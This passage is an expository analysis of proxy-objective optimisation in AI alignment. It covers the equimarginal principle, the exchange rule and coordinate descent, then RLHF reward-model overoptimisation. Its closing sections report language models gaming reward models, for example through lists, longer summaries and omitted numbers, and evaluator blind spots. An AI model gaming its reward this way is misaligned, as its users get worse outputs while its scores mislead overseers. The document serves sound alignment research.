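Moving resources from well-being to revenue and engagement quality raises true utility as long as true utility is less sensitive to well-being than to the other two. The three sensitivities are equal at (5.29, 5.29, 4, 5.29), so true utility peaks there if diversity stays at 4. Moving more resources beyond that point lowers true utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a small transfer from well-being to revenue loses true utility at a rate of 0.5 per unit of resource and regains only about 0.07. As diversity and well-being approach 0, true utility's sensitivity to them grows without limit.

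In this example a feature's sensitivity depends only on its own value, but it can also depend on the other features. If true utility is x × y and the cost is x + y, the sensitivity of x is y and the sensitivity of y is x. At (1, 5), x has a sensitivity of 5 because each extra unit of x adds 5 to the utility and 1 to the cost.

### Why sensitivities are equal at the best state

If a best state uses the whole resource and has every feature above its lower bound, all its features must have equal sensitivities. Economists call this the equimarginal principle. If feature i were more sensitive than feature j, moving a small amount ε of the resource from j to i would increase true utility by about ε times the difference between their sensitivities, so the state would not be the best one.

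Osborne, in *Optimization with an equality constraint*, derives the same condition geometrically for two variables. One curve joins the states that use exactly the whole resource, and other curves each join states that are equally good. At the best state, the resource curve touches one of the others without crossing it. The two curves have the same slope there, so the ratio of marginal utility to marginal cost is the same for both variables. This common ratio is the Lagrange multiplier, λ.

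In the recommender system, the sensitivities are equal only when the features are equal, and (5, 5, 5, 5) is the only such state that uses the whole resource. Each sensitivity there is 0.1, so λ is 0.1. *Optimization with an equality constraint* explains that the multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best attainable value rises as the constraint loosens. In one example, a law makes a firm use equal amounts of two inputs, and a government inspector offers to overlook a small violation in return for a bribe. The most the firm would pay is about λ times the size of the violation. For the recommender system, the highest true utility attainable with R units of resource is 2√R, so raising R from 100 to 101 increases it from 20 to about 20.1, a gain of about λ.

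An optimiser can't take any more of the resource from a feature at its lower bound, so the condition for that feature is weaker. *You, the Kuhn-Tucker Conditions, and You* (Miller, 2007) explains the rule for variables that cannot go below zero. When the resource limit binds, every variable above zero must have a ratio of exactly λ, while a variable at zero may have a ratio of λ or less. The same reasoning applies to any other lower bound.

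This condition helps distinguish harmless minimums from harmful ones. In the example from Neth's footnote, where true utility is x + 2y and the limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the best state has x at 0. The sensitivity there is about 0.18 for x and 0.24 for y, so moving more of the resource from x to y would raise true utility, but x cannot go any lower. In the happiness and beauty example, by contrast, beauty is 19 times as sensitive as happiness in the state where the proxy peaks, and it is at its minimum only because the proxy omits it.

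### When equal sensitivities mislead

Miller warns that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a state can satisfy them without being the best. Suppose true utility is x² + y², the limit is x + y ≤ 10, and neither feature can fall below 0. The sensitivities are 2x and 2y, so both are 10 at (5, 5). True utility is 50 there, but 100 at (0, 10).

The state (5, 5) is the worst of all the states that use the whole resource. The condition that Osborne derives holds at minimums as well as maximums, because a tiny trade makes almost no difference at either. A larger trade shows whether the state is a minimum or a maximum. Moving one unit from y to x leads to (6, 4), which is worth 52. Now x has a sensitivity of 12 and y only 8, so another move in the same direction gains even more. Someone dividing ten years of practice between two musical instruments would be in a similar position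 if mastering one were worth more than playing both moderately well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases from their remedies by assuming that true utility is concave and cost is convex. Concavity means that a mixture of two states is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities, and convexity means that it costs no more than the average of their costs. Suppose that a state s* uses the whole resource and that every feature has the same sensitivity, α. To prove that s* is the best feasible state, compare it with any other feasible state s′:

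1. Because cost is convex, the change in cost from s* to s′ is at least Σ(s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) × ∂c/∂sᵢ, with the derivatives taken at s*. No feasible state costs more than s*, so this sum is zero or negative.
2. Because true utility is concave, it changes by at most Σ(s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) × ∂U/∂sᵢ.
3. Every marginal utility is α times the corresponding marginal cost, so the sum in step 2 is α times the sum in step 1. Since α is positive, true utility cannot rise.

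The proof also works if s* has a feature at its lower bound with a sensitivity below α. Any other feasible state has at least as much of that feature, and any extra adds less than α per unit of cost.

This result does not require concavity. Osborne shows in *Optimization with inequality constraints* that quasiconcavity is enough as long as the marginal utilities are not all zero. A utility function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. The function x² + y² is not quasiconcave, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each worth 100 and the state halfway between them is worth 50. Neth's S-shaped function is quasiconcave even though it is not concave, because quasiconcavity depends only on how a function ranks the states.

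### Falling sensitivity and compactness

As a feature grows, its sensitivity can fall for two reasons. Each additional point may add less true utility (diminishing returns), or it may use up more of the resource that other features need (rising opportunity cost). In the recommender system, only the opportunity cost changes, because every point of revenue adds the same true utility.

*When Goodharting is optimal* shows how much diminishing returns can matter. A robot doesn't know whether its true reward comes from time spent in the left square or the right one, but thinks the left is slightly more likely. If every turn in the correct square is worth the same, the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there. If each additional turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and the robot discounts future rewards, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares.

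Proposition 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper uses falling sensitivity to establish compactness, the condition behind their theorem about arbitrarily large losses. It has three requirements:

- Each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and eventually approaches 0.
- True utility and cost are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one feature apiece.
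- Every feature's marginal cost is always at least some fixed positive number, η.

We can see why these suffice if we start from any state and keep moving in a straight line. If no feature falls, the cost rises until it exceeds the resource limit. If some features fall while others rise, the rising features eventually become less sensitive than the falling ones. From then on, each unit of resource transferred from the falling features to the rising ones reduces true utility. The minimum marginal cost ensures that the falling features keep releasing resource, so the losses grow without limit.

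Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof covers only straight lines, but an unbounded set of states could in principle extend only along a curve. Measuring each feature by the amount of resource it uses rules this out, because the states that are good enough and within the resource limit then form a closed convex set. Every unbounded set of this kind contains an endless straight line.

Sensitivity has to approach 0, not just avoid rising. In Neth's example without compactness, true utility is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. The other requirements hold, but the sensitivities are 1 and 2 in every state, so they never approach 0.

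The three requirements are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. In the happiness and beauty example, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so the marginal cost of each feature approaches 0 as the feature falls. This violates the requirement that marginal cost have a positive minimum, yet compactness holds. The recommender system is also compact, even though the marginal cost of a feature is 0 when its value is 0.

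The proposition would nevertheless be false without the minimum marginal cost. A counterexample keeps the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 but has true utility ln(1 + 2ˣ) + ln(1 + 2ʸ), where ln is the natural logarithm. The sensitivities are 1/(1 + 2ˣ) and 1/(1 + 2ʸ), which fall towards 0 as the features grow, and the utility and constraint functions are both separable. But if y stays at 1, true utility never drops below about 1.10, however far x falls.

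## Exchanging the least sensitive feature for the most sensitive one

Whenever two features differ in sensitivity, shifting a small amount of resources from the less sensitive to the more sensitive one raises true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their remedy for proxy failure on such shifts. Their remedy combines two simpler ones, which are preventing the optimiser from changing omitted features and replacing the proxy as the world changes. Throughout, they assume that true utility is concave, cost is convex, both functions are smooth, and compactness holds. The remedies therefore apply to the same problems where a fixed proxy can do great harm.

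### Keeping the omitted features fixed

Proposition 2 concerns an optimiser that cannot change any omitted feature. The proxy is true utility with the omitted features set to their starting values. In the recommender system, revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D) start at (2, 4, 4, 8), so a proxy based on revenue and engagement quality is A + B + 12. As long as C and D stay at 4 and 8, the proxy equals true utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

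The proposition is true almost by definition and needs neither concavity nor compactness. Its demanding requirement is that the proxy weight its features exactly as true utility does. Suppose the designers maximise 3A + B instead. With C and D fixed, A² + B² can be at most 20, so this proxy peaks at A ≈ 4.24 and B ≈ 1.41, and true utility falls from 18 to 17.66. Fixing the omitted features protects them, but maximising a proxy that gives the remaining features the wrong weights can still reduce true utility.

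Optimising even the correct proxy gains little. The proxy peaks where A and B are both about 3.16, with a true utility of 18.32. The best feasible state is worth 20, so the optimiser achieves only 16% of the possible improvement. Well-being uses 64 of the 100 units of resource, which the optimiser cannot reallocate. A proxy with only one feature would gain nothing, because the starting state uses the whole resource and one feature cannot rise unless another falls.

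### Changing the proxy during optimisation

The other simple remedy lets the omitted features change but allows people to intervene. At regular intervals, a person reviews the path so far and either keeps the current proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restates these results and notes that developers already revise the objectives of deployed machine learning systems constantly. The dissertation compares this to how courts and social norms fill in the terms that the parties left out of a contract.

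By Proposition 3, the power to intervene is worthless if the optimiser is only required to raise the proxy. In the worst case, it raises a proxy feature at rate ε while lowering an omitted feature at rate 1/ε. However short the interval between interventions, a small enough ε makes the loss exceed the gain. For example, the recommender system could raise revenue from 2 to 2.01 while well-being fell from 8 to 0, leaving almost 64 units of the resource unused. True utility would drop to 10.01 before anyone could react. Switching the optimiser off immediately therefore has the best worst case, because it leaves utility unchanged.

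### An optimiser that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying, and they exclude such behaviour by assuming that the optimiser is efficient. An efficient optimiser moves to a feasible state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while keeping every feature at least as close to its starting value and at least one feature closer. It can still reduce well-being, but only to gain more of the proxy features.

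This definition still allows some waste. Suppose the proxy is A + B, and the optimiser cuts well-being from 8 to 7 and puts all the freed resources into engagement quality, reaching (2, 5.57, 4, 7). Raising revenue instead would have given the same proxy score with well-being at 7.43, because revenue takes fewer resources to raise from its low starting level. The definition doesn't rule out the worse state, because the better one moves revenue further from its starting value. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation fixes this by comparing only how far the omitted features move.

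An efficient optimiser can still do harm if it moves resources to the wrong features, so Theorem 3 also requires each feature in the proxy to be strictly more sensitive than every omitted feature. As in Proposition 2, the proxy is true utility with the omitted features set to their starting values, although these features may now change. Under these conditions, there is a neighbourhood of the starting state in which any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

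The proof relies on the gap in sensitivity between the proxy features and the omitted features. Suppose every proxy feature has a sensitivity above α + g, and every omitted feature has one below α − g. In the simplest case, the proxy features only rise. Moving an amount r of the resource from the omitted features to the proxy features then gains at least (α + g)r and loses at most (α − g)r, so true utility rises by at least 2gr. This estimate ignores the curvature of the utility and cost functions, which adds an error proportional to the square of the distance moved. For short enough moves, the error is smaller than the gain.

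At (2, 4, 4, 8), no two-feature proxy meets the theorem's condition, because engagement quality and diversity tie for second place. The designers can use revenue alone. An efficient optimiser then raises revenue at the expense of any of the other features, and in the worst case it does so entirely at the expense of engagement quality or entirely at the expense of diversity. If it reduces engagement quality, true utility rises until revenue and engagement quality are both about 3.16. True utility then declines, and it drops below its starting value once revenue exceeds 4 and engagement quality falls below 2.

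Under Proposition 4, a person therefore updates the proxy before the optimiser can leave the safe neighbourhood. If the optimiser's speed is below v and the interval between updates is δ, it moves less than vδ between updates. True utility is certain to improve if every state within that distance lies in the neighbourhood. An optimiser that moves twice as fast needs updates twice as often. Hadfield-Menell suggests that Theorem 3 may help explain why optimisation tends to work well in the short term, since people design objectives to suit their present circumstances.

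The guarantee fails when more features tie for most sensitive than the proxy can include. Suppose the proxy can include at most two features, and the optimiser happens to raise revenue using resources taken only from well-being. At (4, 4, 4, 7.21), true utility is 19.21, and revenue, engagement quality and diversity are equally sensitive. Any proxy with one or two features must omit at least one of these three, and an efficient optimiser might take resources from that feature instead of from well-being. Further improvement is therefore not guaranteed, although true utility is still 0.79 below its maximum.

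### The exchange rule

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and every other feature stays fixed. The proxy again equals true utility with the other features set to their current values. When the sensitivity ranking changes, the proxy switches to the new pair.

In the worked example, each exchange continues until the pair's sensitivities are equal. For the recommender system, the two features end up with the same value, and the square of that value is the average of their previous squares.

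| Exchange | Squares of the pair | State afterwards (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | | (2, 4, 4, 8) | 18 |
| Well-being (D) for revenue (A) | 64 and 4 become 34 each | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.66 |
| Revenue (A) for engagement quality (B) | 34 and 16 become 25 each | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.83 |
| Well-being (D) for diversity (C) | 34 and 16 become 25 each | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

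After the first exchange, engagement quality and diversity tie as the most sensitive features, at 0.125, and revenue and well-being tie as the least sensitive, at about 0.086. Hadfield-Menell allows any choice between tied features. Here the second exchange reverses part of the revenue gain from the first, because revenue's sensitivity has fallen from 0.25 to 0.086.

The first exchange achieves 83% of the total improvement, and none of the other five possible pairs would gain as much if exchanged first. Pairing well-being with engagement quality or diversity would gain only 0.65, and pairing revenue with either of those two would gain 0.32. Engagement quality and diversity are already equal, so an exchange between them would gain nothing.

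Optimising the fixed proxy A + B from the same start also led through the state (5, 5, 4, 5.83), but then further reduced well-being and diversity until true utility reached 14.14. The exchange rule instead moves resources from well-being to diversity at this point and reaches the best state.

The rule usually doesn't finish after a few exchanges. If the system starts at (1, 3, 5, 8.06), the squares are 1, 9, 25 and 65. Three exchanges turn them into 27, 21, 25 and 27 in some order, which gives a true utility of 19.97. Each further exchange halves the largest remaining deviation from 25, so the system gets closer to (5, 5, 5, 5) but never reaches it.

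### Why the rule converges to the best state

The proof of Proposition 5 has three steps:

1. By Proposition 2, an exchange never lowers true utility. True utility also cannot exceed that of the best feasible state, so it converges to some value.
2. Any state s* with this limiting value uses the whole resource, and all its features have the same sensitivity, α. Otherwise, another exchange could raise true utility above the limit.
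3. Because true utility is concave and cost is convex, no feasible state s′ is better than s*.

The comparison in step 3 shows why, under these assumptions, a state with equal sensitivities is optimal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper makes three slips here. It uses a derivative of U to bound the change in cost, uses a derivative of cost to bound the change in true utility, and ends with a strict inequality, which would make s* better than every other feasible state. The argument shows only that no feasible state is better than s*, and several may be equally good. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation corrects all three slips.

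Step 2 has a more serious gap. It shows that an exchange could improve any state with unequal sensitivities, but the process might approach such a state without reaching it. Suppose engagement quality and diversity are tied for most sensitive, and well-being has far more than its share. The optimiser raises engagement quality slightly, then diversity until it is just ahead, then engagement quality again, with the steps shrinking quickly towards zero. True utility rises every time, yet the process converges to a state where well-being still has too much. The model allows this because it requires only that an optimiser would eventually maximise its proxy, and each new proxy starts a new path.

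We can close the gap by requiring substantial progress at every exchange. *The 2-Coordinate Descent Method for Solving Double-Sided Simplex Constrained Minimization Problems* (Beck, 2013) studies methods that change two variables at a time while keeping their sum fixed. Each step improves the objective by at least half the square of a number that measures how far the current point is from satisfying the optimality conditions. Since the total improvement is finite, that number must approach zero. Maximising a concave utility is equivalent to minimising its negative, which is a convex problem. For convex problems, the objective then converges to its best value if the set of points at least as good as the starting point is bounded. Beck proves this both for exchanges that run to completion, as in the table, and for steps proportional to the difference between the two derivatives.

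### What the rule needs

Without concavity, the rule can get stuck. Suppose true utility is xy + 2z, the limit is x + y + z ≤ 12, and the lower bounds are 1 for x and y and 0 for z. At (1, 1, 10), true utility is 21. Moving a unit from z to x or y adds 1 and loses 2, so no exchange between two features helps. True utility is 36 at (6, 6, 0), but getting there requires raising x and y together, because each adds little while the other is low.

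The rule also gets stuck if the least sensitive feature is at its lower bound. Suppose well-being in the recommender system cannot fall below 8. At (2, 4, 4, 8), the rule still pairs well-being with revenue, but well-being cannot be reduced, so true utility stays at 18. The best state under this bound has the other three features at about 3.46 each, for a true utility of 18.39. Equal sensitivities are no longer the right target, because well-being remains less sensitive than the others even in the best state. Choosing the least sensitive feature among those still above their lower bounds fixes the problem. The rule would then move resources from engagement quality or diversity to revenue, and further exchanges would converge to the best state.

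The rule also works only where the sum-of-squares cost rises as each feature increases. A feature with a value of −1 would have a marginal cost of −2 and a sensitivity of −0.5, so ranking it against the others would make no sense. The worked run avoids this problem because each exchange brings two values closer together, which keeps every feature between 2 and 8.

Some of the other assumptions are stronger than necessary. Neth objects that the rule relies on compactness, which excludes utility functions with a floor. The proof uses compactness only to keep the path bounded, and lower bounds on the features can do the same. Replacing true utility in the recommender system with Neth's S-shaped function wouldn't change the run, because that function preserves the ranking of sensitivities and the point where each exchange peaks.

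The proof of Proposition 5 doesn't require an efficient optimiser or a limit on its speed, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the combined remedy requires the assumptions of both simpler ones. While the other features stay fixed, the proxy equals true utility however far the pair moves, so the exchanges don't have to stay within a safe neighbourhood. The hard requirements are holding every other feature fixed and knowing true utility well enough to choose and carry out each exchange.

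### The same method in numerical optimisation

Computer scientists had used nearly the same procedure for years before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed it as a remedy for misaligned goals. It is common in training support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two groups of examples. Training assigns a number to each example, and a constraint on the total prevents any number from changing alone. Beck credits John Platt's sequential minimal optimisation as the first method to change two of these numbers at a time and solve each resulting problem exactly. Later versions choose the pair that most violates the optimality conditions, which is the pair with the largest and smallest derivatives.

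The match with the exchange rule becomes exact if we measure each feature by the resource it uses. In the recommender system, let rᵢ be the square of feature i. The four amounts must then add up to 100, and true utility is the sum of their square roots. The derivative of true utility with respect to rᵢ is 1/(2√rᵢ), which is the feature's sensitivity. This conversion works whenever total resource use is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. If the resource one feature uses depends on the level of another, the published convergence rates don't apply directly.

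Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent*, prove how fast the method converges when the sum is fixed and the variables have no bounds. The shortfall from the best value after k steps is at most

(1 − 2μ₁/L)ᵏ × the initial shortfall

L limits how fast the derivatives can change, and μ₁ measures how steep the function remains away from its best value. The proof requires the progress available at any point to be at least proportional to the remaining shortfall. Every strongly convex function (one whose curvature never falls below some positive level) meets this condition. Optimisation theorists call this rate linear because each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall. The rate also holds when each exchange runs to completion.

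The guarantee is very weak for the worked run. Between r = 4 and r = 64, the curvature of the square root ranges from 1/32 to 1/2048. With four features, the formula guarantees only that an exchange removes at least 1/128 of the shortfall, but the first exchange removes 83%. All the amounts then lie between 16 and 34, where the curvature varies much less, and the guaranteed reduction rises to about 16%. The second exchange removes half of the remaining shortfall, and the third removes the rest.

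The number of variables, n, doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect μ₁. Choosing pairs at random is guaranteed to remove, on average, at least μ₂/(n²L) of the shortfall per step, where μ₂ is a similar measure of steepness and μ₁ lies between μ₂/n and μ₂. With 100 variables, the guaranteed fraction is therefore between 200 and 20,000 times larger for the greedy choice. These figures compare guarantees, not actual speeds, but greedy choices also converged faster than random ones in Ramesh and colleagues' test with 1,000 variables.

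Lower bounds weaken the guarantee even if the rule skips features that are already at them. If well-being starts at 8 and its bound is 7.99, lowering it to the bound frees only about 0.16 units of resource. Ramesh and colleagues show that the greedy rule can therefore take arbitrarily small steps, and they cannot rule out that it takes exponentially many. The gap in sensitivities also becomes a poor measure of progress. In an example from Beck, one variable is just above its bound, which keeps the gap above 2 at points arbitrarily close to the best one. The gap drops to 0 only at the best point.

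A better rule uses both the gap and how much each variable can move. For problems with lower bounds only, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, Beck gives resources to the variable that benefits most, but takes them from the variable that allows the most progress. After k steps, the shortfall is at most a constant divided by k. This is slower than a linear rate, but the bound requires only that the problem be convex and its derivatives not change too abruptly. In 100 random trials with 100 variables each, this rule was ahead of the plain greedy rule in 82 trials after 10 steps and in all 100 after 100 steps.

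When the variables have both upper and lower bounds, Ramesh and colleagues recover a linear convergence rate that doesn't depend directly on the number of variables. Their method sometimes changes more than two variables in one step, but it moves the extra ones only to their bounds. After a finite number of steps, it changes only two at a time.

Convergence does not require ranking the features. *An almost cyclic 2-coordinate descent method for singly linearly constrained problems* (Cristofari, 2018) describes a method that works through pairs in a nearly fixed order without computing all the derivatives. It converges to points that satisfy the optimality conditions, at a linear rate under additional assumptions. *Faster Convergence of a Randomized Coordinate Descent Method for Linearly Constrained Optimization* (Fang, Xu and Ying, 2017) improves the guarantees for randomly chosen variables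 when the objective is convex and a sum of separate terms.

The recommender system can also reach its best state without a ranking. Suppose the designers start from (2, 4, 4, 8) and equalise revenue with engagement quality, then diversity with well-being, then revenue with diversity, and finally engagement quality with well-being. True utility rises from 18 to 18.32, 18.97, 19.49 and 20. This takes one more exchange than using the sensitivity ranking, but the designers never have to compare all four features at once. They still have to know how true utility trades off the two features in each pair, and keep the other two fixed.

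## What must be measured for the exchange rule to work

The exchange rule reaches the best feasible state only if someone can tell which features are more sensitive. Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack this knowledge. The pair of features in the proxy changes from state to state, so any feature may have to enter the proxy at some point, and someone must then be able to measure it. Ranking the sensitivities also requires knowing how true utility responds to each feature. It is unclear why people who knew all this would need a proxy.

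Many proxies exist because measurement is expensive, not because it is impossible. A platform that can't assess the quality of engagement for every recommendation might still be able to survey its users every few months. During an exchange, its designers would have to track only two features closely, and they would need the full ranking only when choosing a new pair, though holding the other features fixed may require monitoring those too. Reducing the amount of measurement doesn't help with a feature such as community well-being, which may be impossible to measure.

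### Small trades instead of a whole utility function

A better reply to Neth is that the rule needs only local comparisons. A small exchange gains roughly the difference between the two sensitivities for each unit of resource moved, so it raises true utility whenever the feature receiving the resource is the more sensitive one. A larger exchange is a series of small ones, so it raises true utility as long as that ranking holds throughout.

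The designers therefore need to know which sensitivity is larger, but not by how much. They also don't need a scale for true utility or a full ranking of the features, since any correctly ranked pair is enough. For example, a newspaper editor may be confident that one more investigation is worth two fewer celebrity stories without being able to say what the whole newspaper is worth.

This answers only half of the objection. The editor doesn't need the utility function, but still has to recognise a good investigation and know how many celebrity stories it would displace, because a comparison that ignores a feature cannot measure that feature's value.

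Local comparisons also don't provide a function that an optimiser can safely maximise. Developers of language models often train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of human judgement, on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard training method captures which response people prefer but not how strongly. The learned score can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true one even when the reward model perfectly satisfies the training objective. Choosing the next small exchange requires much less information than building a score that is reliable far from the present state.

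### How much error the rule tolerates

Neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out how accurate the sensitivities must be, but a bound follows from the definitions. It assumes that every estimated sensitivity is within e of the true one, the current state uses the whole resource, and no feature is at its lower bound.

1. Errors can account for at most 2e of the estimated gap between two features. If the estimated gap exceeds 2e, the feature that looks more sensitive really is, and a small exchange in its favour raises true utility.
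2. The designers stop when no estimated gap exceeds 2e. The true gap between any two features is then at most 4e.
3. Let dᵢ be the change in feature i between the current state and the best one, multiplied by the feature's current marginal cost. Because cost is convex, these amounts add up to zero or less, so any resource that goes into one feature must come out of another.
4. Because true utility is concave, the remaining improvement is at most the sum of each dᵢ times the sensitivity of feature i. Moving a unit between features gains at most 4e, so the remaining loss is at most 4e × M, where M is the sum of the positive dᵢ.

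In the recommender system, suppose that e is 0.01 and the current state is (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83), in the order revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The true sensitivities are about 0.086 for A and D and 0.125 for B and C. If the estimates are 0.01 too high for A and D and 0.01 too low for B and C, the estimated gap is just under 0.02, and the designers stop. The best state would raise B and C from 4 to 5 at a marginal cost of 8 each, so M is 16 and the bound on the loss is 0.64, compared with an actual loss of 0.34.

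Reducing the estimation error cuts the loss more than proportionally, because a smaller gap also leaves less resource in the wrong place. If e were halved to 0.005, a state with the same pattern of two equal low features and two equal high ones would lose at most about 0.10 at the stopping point, which is nearly three quarters less.

Human judgements are noisy, but noise alone need not stop the rule from working. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. If annotators are equally reliable and err independently, this implies that each is right about 72–85% of the time. A majority of 25 annotators would then be right about 99% of the time, even if each were right only 72% of the time. Judgements become less reliable as two features approach equal sensitivity, but mistakes also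 matter less, because a small trade in the wrong direction then loses very little.

Errors that all the judges share are more serious, because adding judges doesn't remove them. Some shared errors are still harmless. If every judge overestimates every sensitivity by 0.05, the gaps stay the same, and so do the exchanges. Shared errors do harm when the judges all misjudge one feature relative to the others.

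### When nobody can measure community well-being

An unmeasured feature is an extreme case of such an error. Suppose nobody can measure D, so the designers apply the exchange rule only to A, B and C. The result then depends on what happens to D. The other three features share the remaining resource equally in every row of the table after the first.

| Community well-being (D) | A, B and C | A + B + C | True utility |
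|---|---|---|---|
| 8, at the start | 2, 4 and 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Stays at 8 | 3.46 each | 10.39 | 18.39 |
| Falls to 5 | 5 each | 15 | 20 |
| Falls to 1 | 5.74 each | 17.23 | 18.23 |
| Falls to 0 | 5.77 each | 17.32 | 17.32 |

If D stays at 8, the rule still works but achieves only about a fifth of the possible 2-point improvement. Giving up as much as 1.61 points of true utility to include D would be worthwhile, according to Neth's comparison between the burden of measurement and the loss from using a proxy.

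If the optimiser can draw on D, it may pass through the best state without anyone noticing, because the measured total, A + B + C, keeps rising as D falls from 8 to 0. True utility peaks when D is 5 and drops below its starting value only when D is under about 0.72. It ends at 17.32, 0.68 below the start.

Leaving D out is equivalent to estimating its sensitivity as 0. The error is D's true sensitivity, which is 0.0625 at the start, 0.1 when D is 5 and 0.5 when D is 1. At first the error is harmless, because D is the least sensitive feature and should lose resources. The error becomes harmful as D grows scarce, and measurements of the other features don't show this change.

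If D had been scarce at the start, losing any of it would have done harm. Suppose the system starts at (8, 4, 4, 2), where true utility is also 18. Balancing the other three features while D stays at 2 raises true utility to 18.97, but then moving anything out of D lowers it. Designers can't tell from the measured features alone whether D is abundant or scarce, so they don't know whether to protect it or draw on it.

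### Updating a reward model from fresh judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a practical test of updating a proxy. People compare pairs of a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Like the exchange rule, iterated RLHF replaces the proxy as the state changes, but the new proxy doesn't consist of two chosen features, and nothing holds the other features fixed.

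Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million or 160 million. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. They tested the results on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

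In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point (a statistical measure of how much its responses had changed) passed about 200 nats. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model from its original version in every round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at that distance. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four with every design.

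Restarting was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, the language model overoptimised in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final versions gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

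In theory, the exchange rule lets the optimiser move resources back to a feature that has lost too many. But prolonged optimisation of a trained network reduces the variety of its responses, which leaves less for later rounds to work with. Updating the proxy may therefore come too late unless developers can also undo the old proxy's effects.

The experiment's conditions are also more favourable to iteration than real ones would be. The gold model gives consistent answers and, by construction, takes into account everything that counts towards the gold score. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested whether fresh judgements can correct a proxy when the judge perceives everything that matters, an assumption Neth disputes. Human judges who overlooked a feature would overlook it in every round.

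More rounds may not solve this. Wolf and colleagues discuss conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a reward model that further retraining would not change. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses, but their training method does not guarantee this. Even if retraining did settle, the resulting reward model could still omit a feature that the judges also omit.

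In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues expect this to happen often. They argue that a reward model compresses many human concerns into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument, for example, may score the same. As language models and their evaluators adapt to each other, they often stabilise these blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to unify many kinds of failure. It is compatible with the improvement Wolf and colleagues found, because new comparisons can expose a reward model's blind spot only if the judge doesn't share it.

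### What ensembles of reward models can and cannot correct

Developers can use several reward models at once instead of replacing one with another over time. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five on the same data, varying only the random seed, and again used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to evaluate the results. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the five disagreed.

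In one test, Coste and colleagues generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average result for a single reward model, or about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, and simple averaging showed it only with the mislabelled data. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

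In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on the responses that optimisation favoured. Two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

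Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, then had a larger reward model compare it with the original model's output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

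Yet they also found five ways of gaming the score that survived even in the more varied ensembles:

- Answers from an assistant increasingly took the form of lists. The share rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages from the source.
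- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

The human raters had shown no preference for the lists, so reward models can share blind spots that don't come from bias in the judgements. Models that learn from the same comparisons can also make the same mistake about responses unlike any they were trained on. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble won't reveal such shared mistakes. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, because it works only if at least one member does not overrate the response.

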